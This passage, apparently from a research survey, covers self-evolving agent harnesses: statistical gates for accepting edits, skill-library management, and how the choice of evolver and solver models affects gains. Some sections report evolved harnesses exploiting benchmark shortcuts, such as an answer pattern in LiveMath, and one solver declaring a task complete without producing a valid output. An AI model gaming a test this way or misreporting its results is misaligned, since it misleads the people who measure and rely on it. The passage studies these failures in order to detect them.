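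The part that matters most can also change with the task. When Yu and colleagues removed individual functions from Recuris, success on the retail tasks fell by 17.3 points without the display of unfinished goals, but by only 0.7 points without the review of database changes before they are made. On the airline tasks, removing the review lowered success by 13.5 points, and removing the display had no measurable effect. An evolver that learned from retail failures to check the display first would therefore check the wrong part on airline tasks.

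Several edits may repair the same failure, so a successful edit does not prove that the part it changed caused the failure. A successful edit may still be enough for an evolver, provided that it does not break other tasks.

Faults are harder to find when two parts are faulty at once. If the server-log parser is outdated and an old instruction also keeps the solver from calling it, correcting either one alone changes nothing, so an evolver that tests one part at a time would rule out both and might attribute the failure to the model. Testing the two corrections together would reveal the cause, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of parts. AHE's seven kinds of file allow 7 single tests and 21 tests of pairs, and each test needs several reruns with and without the change.

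## Deciding which edits to keep

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad edit, so a loop needs a gate, a check that each edit must pass to be kept. Gates range from a syntax check to review by a person.

| Gate | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file parses | Broken code and missing fields | Bad content in a valid file | Almost nothing |
| The failed task now passes | Edits that do not fix their target | Lucky passes and damage to other tasks | One or a few attempts |
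| Old tasks still pass | Regressions on those tasks | Damage to any other task | An attempt at every old task, for every edit |
| Unseen tasks improve | Fixes that work only on the tasks the evolver studied | Lucky gains, and regressions hidden in the average | A separate set of tasks with reliable grading |
| The gain passes a statistical test | Most lucky gains | Small real gains | More tasks or repeated attempts |
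| A person approves | Edits that cheat the test or break an unwritten rule | Side effects that are hard to see in the text | The time of someone who knows the work |

A loop can start with checks that take little compute and run the more demanding ones only on edits that pass. For skill files, *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes a checking program with 385 rules. A-Evolve's verifier also runs new tools, and Voyager requires a new program to complete its target task.

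For the log reader, a parser that handles only the new format would pass the first two gates. It would fail the third only if the old tasks include a report on last month's logs. A reviewer who knows that someone still needs those reports could reject the parser without a test, but might overlook a less obvious side effect.

### How much a higher score proves

Suppose a gate uses 100 tasks, and 9 outcomes flip when the same agent takes the test twice, which is close to the rate Fang and colleagues measured for MemPro. If the flips are independent and equally likely either way, each changes the score by 1 or −1 and has a variance of 1. The variances sum to 9, so the change in score has a standard deviation of √9 = 3 points. An unchanged agent would gain 4 points or more on roughly one retest in ten, so a gain of 4 is weak evidence that an edit helped.

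The numbers of repairs and regressions are more informative than the net score. A *sign test* uses only the tasks whose outcome changed and computes how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. An edit with 12 repairs and 4 regressions has a net gain of eight tasks and a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. For the same net gain, the p-value is 0.008 with eight repairs and no regressions, and about 0.4 with 40 repairs and 32 regressions.

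A loop that tests many edits will also accept some useless ones by chance. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such edits passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering the limit to 0.25% per edit would bring that chance below 5%, but the gate would then reject even the edit with eight repairs and no regressions.

Many gates use far fewer than 100 tasks. In Recuris, scores from two tests of an unchanged memory on 10 to 14 tasks could differ by about 12 points, and Yu and colleagues conclude that their gate mostly discarded noise. With the updates it accepted, the agent failed 9.5% of the tasks it had previously solved reliably, compared with 25.9% when they reran it with an unchanged memory. The first figure is lower partly because the gate chose updates that did well on these tasks.

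### SAGE: weighing repairs against regressions

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add a statistical gate to SkillOpt, which normally keeps any edit to its skill document that raises the validation score. SAGE runs the old and new documents on the same tasks and counts w repairs and ℓ regressions. It accepts an edit only if all three of these conditions hold:

- w − λℓ > 0, where λ is the number of repairs needed to make up for one regression.
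- The share of repairs among the changed outcomes is significantly above λ/(1 + λ), according to an exact one-sided test.
- The edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the old document solved.

With λ = 1, the edit with 12 repairs and 4 regressions has a one-sided p-value of 0.04, half the two-sided value, so it passes at the usual 5% level. With λ = 2, the p-value is 0.34 and the edit fails.

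The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4 as the solver. The regression rate is the share of solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, usual gate → SAGE (%) | Final score, usual gate → SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5 → 0 | 34.2 → 48.8 |
| OfficeQA | 42.8 → 0 | 32.9 → 45.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6 → 0 | 47.6 → 51.2 |
| SearchQA | 4.8 → 3.7 | 81.7 → 84.2 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5 → 1.9 | 66.6 → 72.9 |

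Across four models and five benchmarks, SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing outcomes task by task accounted for 6.2 of these points, and the significance test accounted for the other 2.5. Wang and colleagues argue that SAGE helps most where the usual gate causes many regressions. The results on LiveMath and OfficeQA fit this claim, but ALFWorld gained more than SpreadsheetBench despite having far fewer regressions to prevent.

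SAGE controls the chance of error for one comparison, but it reuses the same validation tasks for every edit.

### PACE: stopping when the evidence is strong enough

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the usual gate to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many hypotheses on the same data and reports the ones that look significant. PACE treats each test as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for every repair and by 0.5 for every regression, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. If the edit is useless, repairs are no more likely than regressions, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the system checks.

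Eight repairs in a row raise the stake to 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20, so the test can stop there and the edit passes. Twelve repairs and four regressions leave the stake at 8.1, so the edit fails unless the stake reached 20 earlier.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts another model edited. The gates judged edits on 40 problems, and a fresh set of 120 showed whether each accepted edit had really helped. When no real improvement was available, the usual gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help. PACE accepted almost none. In runs with one large improvement available, PACE accepted only that edit. When the available improvement was only about 18 points, PACE's caution limited its gain to 14 points, while the usual gate gained 18.

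Like SAGE, PACE limits the error for each edit but not for the whole run. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (2026) proposes a sequential test that covers a whole round of candidates and can also reject all of them.

### Small losses that add up

Most gates compare an edit with the latest version, so performance on one category of task can decline step by step. Suppose a gate allows any category to lose two points as long as the average rises. After ten accepted edits, one category could be 20 points below its starting level.

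Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prevent this by comparing each category's score with a fixed reference, either its starting score or the best score it has reached. They tested this in a prompt-editing loop. Without a reference, at least one category's score fell seriously at some point in 13 of 30 runs, even though the average rose. With either reference, this happened in none of 30 runs. The losses were never visible in the final prompt, so they would matter mainly to people who use the agent while it is still changing.

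A fixed reference makes the gate reject more edits, and a firm guarantee takes a lot of data. With n fresh tasks in each of K categories and m versions to test, every estimated score is within

ε = √(ln(2Km/δ) / 2n)

of the true one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For two versions, five categories and a 95% probability, an error of at most five points takes about 1,200 tasks per category, more than AppWorld has in total. The evolver must not see the gate's tasks either, or it could write edits to suit them.

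In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar hidden decline when they applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to Gomoku, a board game won by placing five stones in a row. The score that guided the search roughly doubled between the first and last accepted versions. But on a fixed set of positions, two of the later versions missed good moves that their parents had found and found no new ones.

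Time limits can hide losses too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of edits can each raise the score under a fixed time limit while the agent solves fewer tasks overall. An edit might bring one slow task within the limit but break another that the agent could solve only with more time, which the test already counted as a failure. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

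### Checking skills before the agent uses them

A bad skill can also affect later ones, because the evolver reads the existing library when it writes new skills. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent learn from 50 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks over five rounds, once keeping every new skill and once keeping only those that passed a gate. The table shows pass@1 on those tasks.

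| Round | No gate: success (%) | No gate: skills | Gate: success (%) | Gate: skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 35 | 52 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 15 |
| 3 | 62 | 105 | 62 | 25 |
| 4 | 52 | 141 | 68 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 179 | 72 | 37 |

Each new skill first goes through three checks. Its file must have the required fields, the agent must do no worse with it on 14 separate tasks, and a language model must find no invented facts, contradictions or unsafe advice. A second stage tests the skills that pass together. It starts with no skills, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score on the 14 tasks, and stops when no other skill helps.

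The final score fell by 10 points without the trial runs, 8 without the joint selection, 4 without the model's review, and 2 without the file check. The trial runs also use the most tokens. An attempt used 0.8 to 0.9 million on average, so testing one skill on 14 tasks could take about 12 million.

The rise and fall without a gate is suggestive, but the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and the agent was tested on the same 50 tasks it had learned from. The ungated library of 179 skills was still useful on simpler work. On 200 short command-line tasks, it scored 65.5%, compared with 57.5% for three handwritten skills and 69.0% for the gated library.

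Deleting bad skills afterwards did not fully repair the damage. Removing eight harmful skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round 3, and removing every skill derived from them as well recovered 6.7. Shang and colleagues call the contamination irreversible, but that is true only when skills are removed selectively. A system that had saved the whole library from round 3 could restore it, though it would lose any good skills added since. The system in *MemSkill* (2026) restores a saved library whenever a new one scores below the best so far.

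### Why more skills can make an agent worse

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that a simple search for the right skill can start to fail once a library holds somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills. Similar descriptions seem to matter more than the number of skills. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a model always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills. When the library contained pairs of skills with similar descriptions, such as one for adding numbers and one for averaging them, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%.

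Two skills for the same job can also compete. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Claude Code in which installing a second skill displaced the first in about one run in five. The paper's own tests put both skills in the prompt, for example two sets of rules for describing a code change. The model followed one skill and ignored the other, even the rules that did not conflict. Merging the two into one skill preserved both sets of rules.

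Even compatible skills can fail if an agent calls them in the wrong order. In Ban and colleagues' Gomoku experiment, a Voyager agent had sound skills for attack and defence, but the script that called them prioritised blocking the opponent over taking a win. The agent missed all 20 of its chances to win in one move. Testing each skill alone would not have revealed the fault.

Repeated edits can also fill a single skill with details. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells such as P6:Q6. Each rule came from a real failure, but many would be useless in another spreadsheet.

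### When to delete, split or hide a skill

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, study a loop called Ratchet, in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes skills from repeated failures on hard programming problems. Ratchet scores each skill as

c = (successes − failures) / uses

It retires a skill with c ≤ −0.10 after at least 100 uses. It also keeps at most 50 skills active and removes the one with the lowest score when it needs space. The table shows how much success on 40 held-out problems rose over 100 rounds, averaged over three runs.

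| Version | Gain (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.8 | 1.8 |
| Up to 100 active skills | 31.7 | 11.0 |
| No guidance on how to write skills | 18.7 | 3.6 |
| Skills never shown to the solver | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Retirement after 20 uses if c ≤ 0 | −1.9 | 1.0 |

Retiring skills too soon left only two in the library and eliminated the gain. Doubling the limit mainly made the results less predictable. Zhang and colleagues did not test letting the library grow without limit, so the experiment doesn't show that doing so would have harmed this agent.

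Their score also does not distinguish a bad skill from a hard task. If a skill raises success from 25% to 40%, c is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and Ratchet would retire it despite the improvement. Ratchet can reverse such a mistake because it stores retired skills, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in a longer paper, *Ratchet*.

A better measure compares success with and without the skill. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, do this with a method called ASSAY, which runs the agent on 15 development tasks with 12 random selections of skills. It then changes the library in three steps:

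1. Split. If a skill's effect differs by at least 40 points between tasks, a model rewrites it as two skills with different conditions. A rule to read every page of results, for example, becomes one rule for browsing and another for buying a known item. ASSAY keeps the split only if the development score does not fall.
2. Retire. It removes skills whose average effect is less than 10 points in either direction.
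3. Merge. Among near-duplicates, it keeps the one with the best average effect.

Before each new task, ASSAY also hides skills that seemed to hurt performance on similar development tasks. With GPT-5.1 on AppWorld's normal test, changing the library raised success from 67.9% to 69.9%, and hiding skills raised it to 77.4%. So choosing skills for each task helped more than deleting them for all tasks.

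The estimates for individual skills are weak. More than 90% of skills appeared to have effects that differed by at least 40 points, but with only 12 selections, chance alone would produce such a difference for nearly every skill. The estimates were still somewhat informative, because hiding the skills that looked most helpful lowered success by 4.7 points.

A skill can become wrong without being edited if an outside service changes. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) extract each skill's assumptions about its environment and check them directly. With the best model, this method found 76% of known breaks and raised no false alarms. In the log reader, such a check could flag the old field name soon after the update, whereas Ratchet would wait for 100 uses. Deleting the old parsing skill would break reports on last month's logs, so it is safer to split it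 into one skill for each format.

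## Choosing the model that edits and the model that works

A builder who can afford only one strong model has to decide whether to use it as the evolver, which edits the harness, or as the solver, which does the tasks. The solver runs on every task, while the evolver runs only when there is something to edit, so an expensive evolver may add little to the total cost. Researchers disagree about how much a strong evolver improves the score.

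### The evolution-scaling hypothesis

In the A-Evolve paper, Lin and colleagues propose that an agent improves further when more computation goes into editing it. Let C be the computation available for editing, and let P*(C) be the best expected score that any editing method could reach within that budget, with the tasks and the computation per task held fixed. The *evolution-scaling hypothesis* is that

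P*(C₁) < P*(C₂) whenever C₁ < C₂.

The hypothesis is partly true by definition. A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, so the best possible score cannot fall. Under the hypothesis, that score also always rises, but it cannot rise further once the solver completes every task. The hypothesis is also about the best possible method, and a real method can do worse with a larger budget.

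Lin and colleagues tested the idea on AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the solver. They varied the number of editing steps from 1 to 12, and at each step the evolver read a batch of ten attempts. The score kept rising with more steps, whereas AWM's soon levelled off. But more steps also gave the evolver more attempts to learn from, so this test does not separate the effect of more computation from that of more evidence.

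*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) reports that none of four editing methods improved consistently with a larger pool of training tasks. AHE scored 63.0% on a set of software tasks after learning from 80 tasks, but 57.7% after learning from 200.

To test the effect of a stronger evolver, Lin and colleagues kept Haiku 4.5 as the solver and compared Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as evolvers. The solver did better with each larger evolver. Sonnet proposed 21 edits and got four tools past the verifier, after repairing two that had failed. Haiku proposed 25 edits and got one tool through, with eight failures. In one task involving payment requests, the solver finished in eight steps with Sonnet's edits. With Haiku's, it made 14 exploratory calls and created the right requests, but never marked the task complete.

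This supports paying for a stronger evolver, but only for one solver and 50 test tasks, with evolvers from a single company.

### Seven models in two roles

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, which shares several authors with the A-Evolve paper, gives nearly the opposite advice. Lin and colleagues distinguish the ability to write useful edits from the ability to use them. They used SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (500 requests that each need several calls to real external tools) and SkillsBench (86 tasks from 11 fields).

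Seven models were each tested as the evolver with the same three solvers: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows each evolver's average gain over the unedited solvers, in percentage points.

| Evolver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
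| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst evolvers were never more than 3.1 points apart, and no model led on every benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B came within a point of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and beat it on SkillsBench. For the data-processing task where the agent had left out a filter, both models wrote skills with the same five steps, and either skill was enough to solve the task.

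The differences between evolvers are small partly because the gains are small. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B are three points apart, which is the difference between a modest gain and almost none. On SkillsBench, Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Opus is about four more successes among 258 pairs of solver and task, which could easily be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 14 to 19 points as a solver, while neither Claude solver gained more than four. Because two of the three solvers improved so little, even a much better evolver would be hard to see in the average.

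Lin and colleagues compared six models as solvers by giving them edits from three evolvers. The table shows each solver's success rate in percent without edits and with edits from the best of the three evolvers.

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 29.3 | 4.7 → 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 | 28.0 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
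| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 5.8 → 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 24.4 → 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 61.0 → 64.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 |

On the two larger benchmarks, mid-strength solvers gained most. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Qwen3-235B improved by 19.3 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for Opus 4.6. Lin and colleagues argue that the strongest solvers gained little because they already solve many tasks. This explanation fits SWE-bench Verified better than SkillsBench, where Opus 4.6 failed three quarters of the tasks and still gained only 5.8 points.

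They conclude that builders should spend on the solver. Opus 4.6 with its worst evolver beat Qwen3-235B with its best evolver by 18.6 to 35.2 points. However, Opus was already far ahead before any editing. The comparison is a good reason to use a stronger solver if the budget allows, but it does not show whether a stronger evolver is worth its price once the solver is fixed.

### Skills that the solver does not load or follow

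Weak solvers have the most room to improve, so their small gains need a different explanation. Lin and colleagues examined the SkillsBench trajectories, where the solver has to request a skill before it can read the full text. They counted how often each solver loaded at least one skill. Another model, which wasn't shown the solver's name, then judged whether the solver had followed the skill. The last column multiplies the two rates.

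| Solver | Loaded a skill (%) | Followed it once loaded (%) | Loaded and followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1 | 14.2 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6 | 44.2 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 48 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1 | 35.0 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 72 |

In one task, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request to load it in the same message as its analysis and plan. The environment accepts only one action at a time, so it rejected the message, and Qwen3-32B worked without the skill. In another task, turning an essay into an audiobook, it loaded a skill that listed several ways to generate speech, to be tried in order. The first attempt ended in a missing-file error. Qwen3-32B never tried the alternatives, and by the tenth turn it had declared the task complete without a valid recording.

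Weak solvers also follow a skill less closely as they work. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after it loaded the skill to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

These failures don't fully explain the gains. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus 4.6, although it rarely loaded a skill and followed it. Qwen3-235B almost always loaded one and gained only 1.1 points.

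Lin and colleagues recommend training models to load skills and to keep following them. A builder who cannot train the solver could instead change the harness so that it accepts a request to load a skill even when the message also contains other text, or loads the skill automatically. Recuris's results support this approach, since its solver did much better when the harness chose when to show each skill.

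### Evo-Bench: rewriting the harness code

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, found much larger differences between evolvers. Their solver is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its first harness has only a command line and a way to submit an answer. The evolver can rewrite all of the harness's code. It has up to 48 hours, 1,000 steps and 20 rounds of testing on 160 tasks whose trajectories and scores it can read. The solver then uses the final harness on 448 held-out tasks. These cover search (difficult web and expert-knowledge questions), office work (such as producing reports and spreadsheets) and general agent tasks, which the solver must complete in all three attempts. Search and office work each count twice as much as general tasks in the overall score.

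| Evolver | Search | Office | General | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 11.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 | 9.7 |
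| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 6.2 |
| Human-built harnesses | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 17.8 |

Search accounts for about 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6 points. The starting harness had no dedicated search tools, and Sol wrote tools that search the web, fetch pages and remove irrelevant markup. Office work hardly improved with any evolver, perhaps because it depends on specialised procedures that are harder to discover.

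The last row combines three harnesses, each built by people for one kind of task, whereas each evolver had to produce a single harness for all three kinds. Sol's harness uses separate prompts and tools for each kind of task. On general tasks, it beat the human-built harness by 3.1 points, or two tasks out of 64. Huang and colleagues ran each evolver only once, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

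They repeated the experiment with two other solvers and two of the evolvers:

| Solver | Starting harness | Qwen3.7-Max as evolver | GLM-5.2 as evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

Here the solver with the lowest starting score gained the most. The choice of evolver mattered most with the strongest solver, GLM-5.2, largely because Qwen3.7-Max's edits lowered its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

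#### Losing a good version

Some evolvers found a good harness but submitted a worse one. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 on the visible tasks in round 10. Five rounds later, it added a faulty check that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. It repaired most of the damage but submitted a version that scored 45.4, and treated most of the gap as noise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro peaked at 46.5 in round 3 and submitted a version that scored 42.6. Kimi K2.7 Code went back to its best version before submitting.

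Evo-Bench therefore partly measures how well the evolver manages its own experiments. A loop that automatically returned the version with the best validation score would probably help weaker evolvers more than careful ones.

### Why the findings differ

No experiment has isolated the reason why evolvers differed so much more in Evo-Bench, so the explanations here are inferences from the two designs.

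The kind of edit probably matters. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, the evolver wrote skills, plus prompts and memories on MCP-Atlas. A small model can write a decent page of advice, and if the solver ignores good advice, all evolvers look alike. In Evo-Bench, the evolver wrote code that runs even if the solver ignores it. Better code can help more, but a single error can make almost every task fail.

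The evolvers also had different opportunities to learn from their mistakes. Lin and colleagues' evolver edited the harness after each batch and could not test an edit first, while an evolver in Evo-Bench could compare up to 20 versions. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 for 10, 15 and 20 rounds, increasing the allowed time and steps in proportion. Both models scored higher with each increase, as the evolution-scaling hypothesis predicts.

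The scoring method may also have narrowed the differences between evolvers. Lin and colleagues scored each task with the harness as it was when the task arrived, so their average includes early tasks that the solver attempted when the harness had few or no edits. Suppose one evolver's gain grows steadily from 0 to 10 points over the run and another's from 0 to 20. The final harnesses are 10 points apart, but the averages are only 5 points apart. Evo-Bench scores only the final harness.

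Huang and colleagues used 12 harnesses written by four models to choose tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, which makes differences between evolvers easier to see. Three of those four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, then took the top three places, so the selection may have favoured them.

#### Fixed and open procedures

Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, tested a related explanation, that a fixed procedure hides differences between evolvers. They compared SkillOpt, which prescribes when to run the solver, how to edit and which versions to keep, with an open procedure that lets the evolver decide these things within the same limits. Both procedures edited only the text of a skill. The solver was always Qwen3.5-4B, which initially scored 30.7% on LiveMath and 66.9% on SearchQA, a set of factual questions. The table shows its final scores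 in percent.

| Benchmark and procedure | Qwen3.5-4B as evolver | Qwen3.5-27B as evolver | GPT-5.5 as evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath, fixed | 55.7 | 58.9 | 61.3 |
| LiveMath, open | no valid action | 49.2 | 65.3 |
| SearchQA, fixed | 65.8 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| SearchQA, open | no valid action | 68.1 | 75.1 |

Replacing the 27-billion-parameter evolver with GPT-5.5 raised the LiveMath score by 2.4 points with the fixed procedure and by 16.1 points with the open one. A stronger evolver can therefore help a lot even when the edits are only text, if it has to plan the work itself. With a weaker evolver, the fixed procedure worked better.

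When GPT-5.5 rewrote the skill without seeing any attempts, the LiveMath score fell from 30.7% to 27.4%, so the model's success did not come only from already knowing how to write a good skill.

### Results with later models

Other experiments with models from 2026 also suggest that the evolver matters when it has a lot of freedom. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) tested five evolvers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with the same solver. Its method beat a simpler one with all five, but the margin varied.

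In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, each model started with a 49-line harness and rewrote it. The table shows average success on held-out tasks from five benchmarks.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | +5.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 |

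The stronger model in each family gained more. Each model did both the editing and the solving, so we can't tell from the scores which role held the weaker models back, but Luna's edits clearly did harm. Luna added code that deletes older messages when a conversation becomes long. The solver then lost information it needed and took longer. Luna misread the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the harness's message history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%. The loop checked only that each new version ran, so a check that also compared scores might have stopped the decline.

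Ding and colleagues also ran their shortcut tests on solvers of different strengths. With Meta-Harness, all five solvers reached 100% on the ALFWorld search tasks, so the weakest gained most, but almost entirely through shortcuts. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains left after removing shortcuts and extra computation were about 15 points for Qwen3-4B, 31 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 8 for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. This resembles Lin and colleagues' finding that mid-strength solvers gain most. But these are gains on the search tasks, and on held-out tasks Qwen3.6-27B did worse with the new harness than with the old one.

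### Paying for the evolver or for tests

A stronger evolver can be much more expensive. In Evo-Bench, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16.6 points and cost more than $500 in evolver fees. GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points for under $40, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 9.4 for less than a dollar. These figures exclude the cost of the solver's attempts, and a full run needs up to 4,480 of them. The more expensive run could be worthwhile for an agent that will do thousands of tasks a day, if the extra gain carries over to those tasks.

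A builder can also spend the money on testing edits before the evolver submits them. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a fairly small evolver, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which activates only 6 billion of its 176 billion parameters at a time. Meta-Harness raised the share of 108 held-out bug-fixing tasks that the solver, Qwen3.8-27B, completed from 34.0% to 39.2%. The score reached 39.8% when the evolver could try a draft on one training task before submitting it, and 41.1% when it could also rewrite its own instructions and tools. Without the trial runs, this self-rewriting produced no harness that beat the starting one on the validation tasks.

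The increase from 39.2% to 41.1% is only about two tasks, and each result comes from a single run of the loop. The full system, VERSE, can also replay failures and change suspected steps. Its advantage was clearer on 107 newer tasks, most of them in programming languages other than the one it had learned from. The best harness made with VERSE solved 37.7% of these, and the best made without it solved 29.3%.

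For the agent that can no longer read its server logs, almost any of these evolvers could write a note giving the field's new location. A stronger evolver has more chance to be useful in rewriting the parser to handle both formats and checking that old reports still work. If the solver often fails to load its skills, the harness should run the new parser automatically when a log arrives.

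## Measuring whether the agent has improved

A score can rise after an edit because the agent does better work, because the new harness contains shortcuts that fit the test, or because it uses more computation on each task. It can also rise by chance. Ding and colleagues, who disabled shortcuts and matched computation in their tests of Meta-Harness and SkillOpt, split the total gain as

S₁ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₁*) + (S₀* − S₀) + (S₁* − S₀*)

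S₀ and S₁ are the scores of the starting and evolved harnesses. S₁* is the evolved harness's score without the detected shortcuts, and S₀* is the starting harness's score with as much computation as the evolved one uses. The gain from shortcuts is S₁ − S₁*, the gain from extra computation is S₀* − S₀, and the upper limit on real improvement is S₁* − S₀*. In 21 combinations of model, benchmark and method with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

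A sound test has to rule out these other explanations by scoring the agent on held-out tasks, repeating each run, giving rival methods the same budget, and rerunning the agent without the new artifact.

### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

Testing on held-out tasks reveals when a harness has memorized answers to particular training tasks, but it may not reveal a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice test, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search have an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and this option is always the right answer. Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all found this pattern, which also appears in the held-out questions. With Meta-Harness's edits, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that have such an option but only 22 of the 71 that don't, so its overall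 score of 60% is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

Choosing the version with the best validation score is only a partial remedy. When Ding and colleagues did this with Meta-Harness, the held-out score rose in ten settings and fell in six.

A test on a different benchmark is harder to pass with such shortcuts. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks for editing and the other 450 for testing, so its test tasks are separate but come from the same benchmark. *DarwinX* (2026) also runs a harness developed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified without changing it.

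### Extra attempts with the same budget

A loop that edits a harness makes many attempts, so a fair comparison gives the unedited agent the same number of attempts. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), asking a model for more programs did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary method, on nine problems with a budget of $20 per problem.

Wang and colleagues, who removed AHE's outside help, made a similar comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the benchmark that corrects 28 of the 89 tasks in 2.0. They compared four methods, each with five attempts' worth of budget per task and the same minimal starting harness:

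- Parallel attempts: the solver makes five independent attempts.
- Sequential attempts: the solver reads a summary of its last attempt before the next one.
- Harness evolution: AHE edits one harness for all tasks over five rounds, with one attempt per task in each round.
- Task-specific evolution: the evolver edits a separate harness for each task after each attempt.

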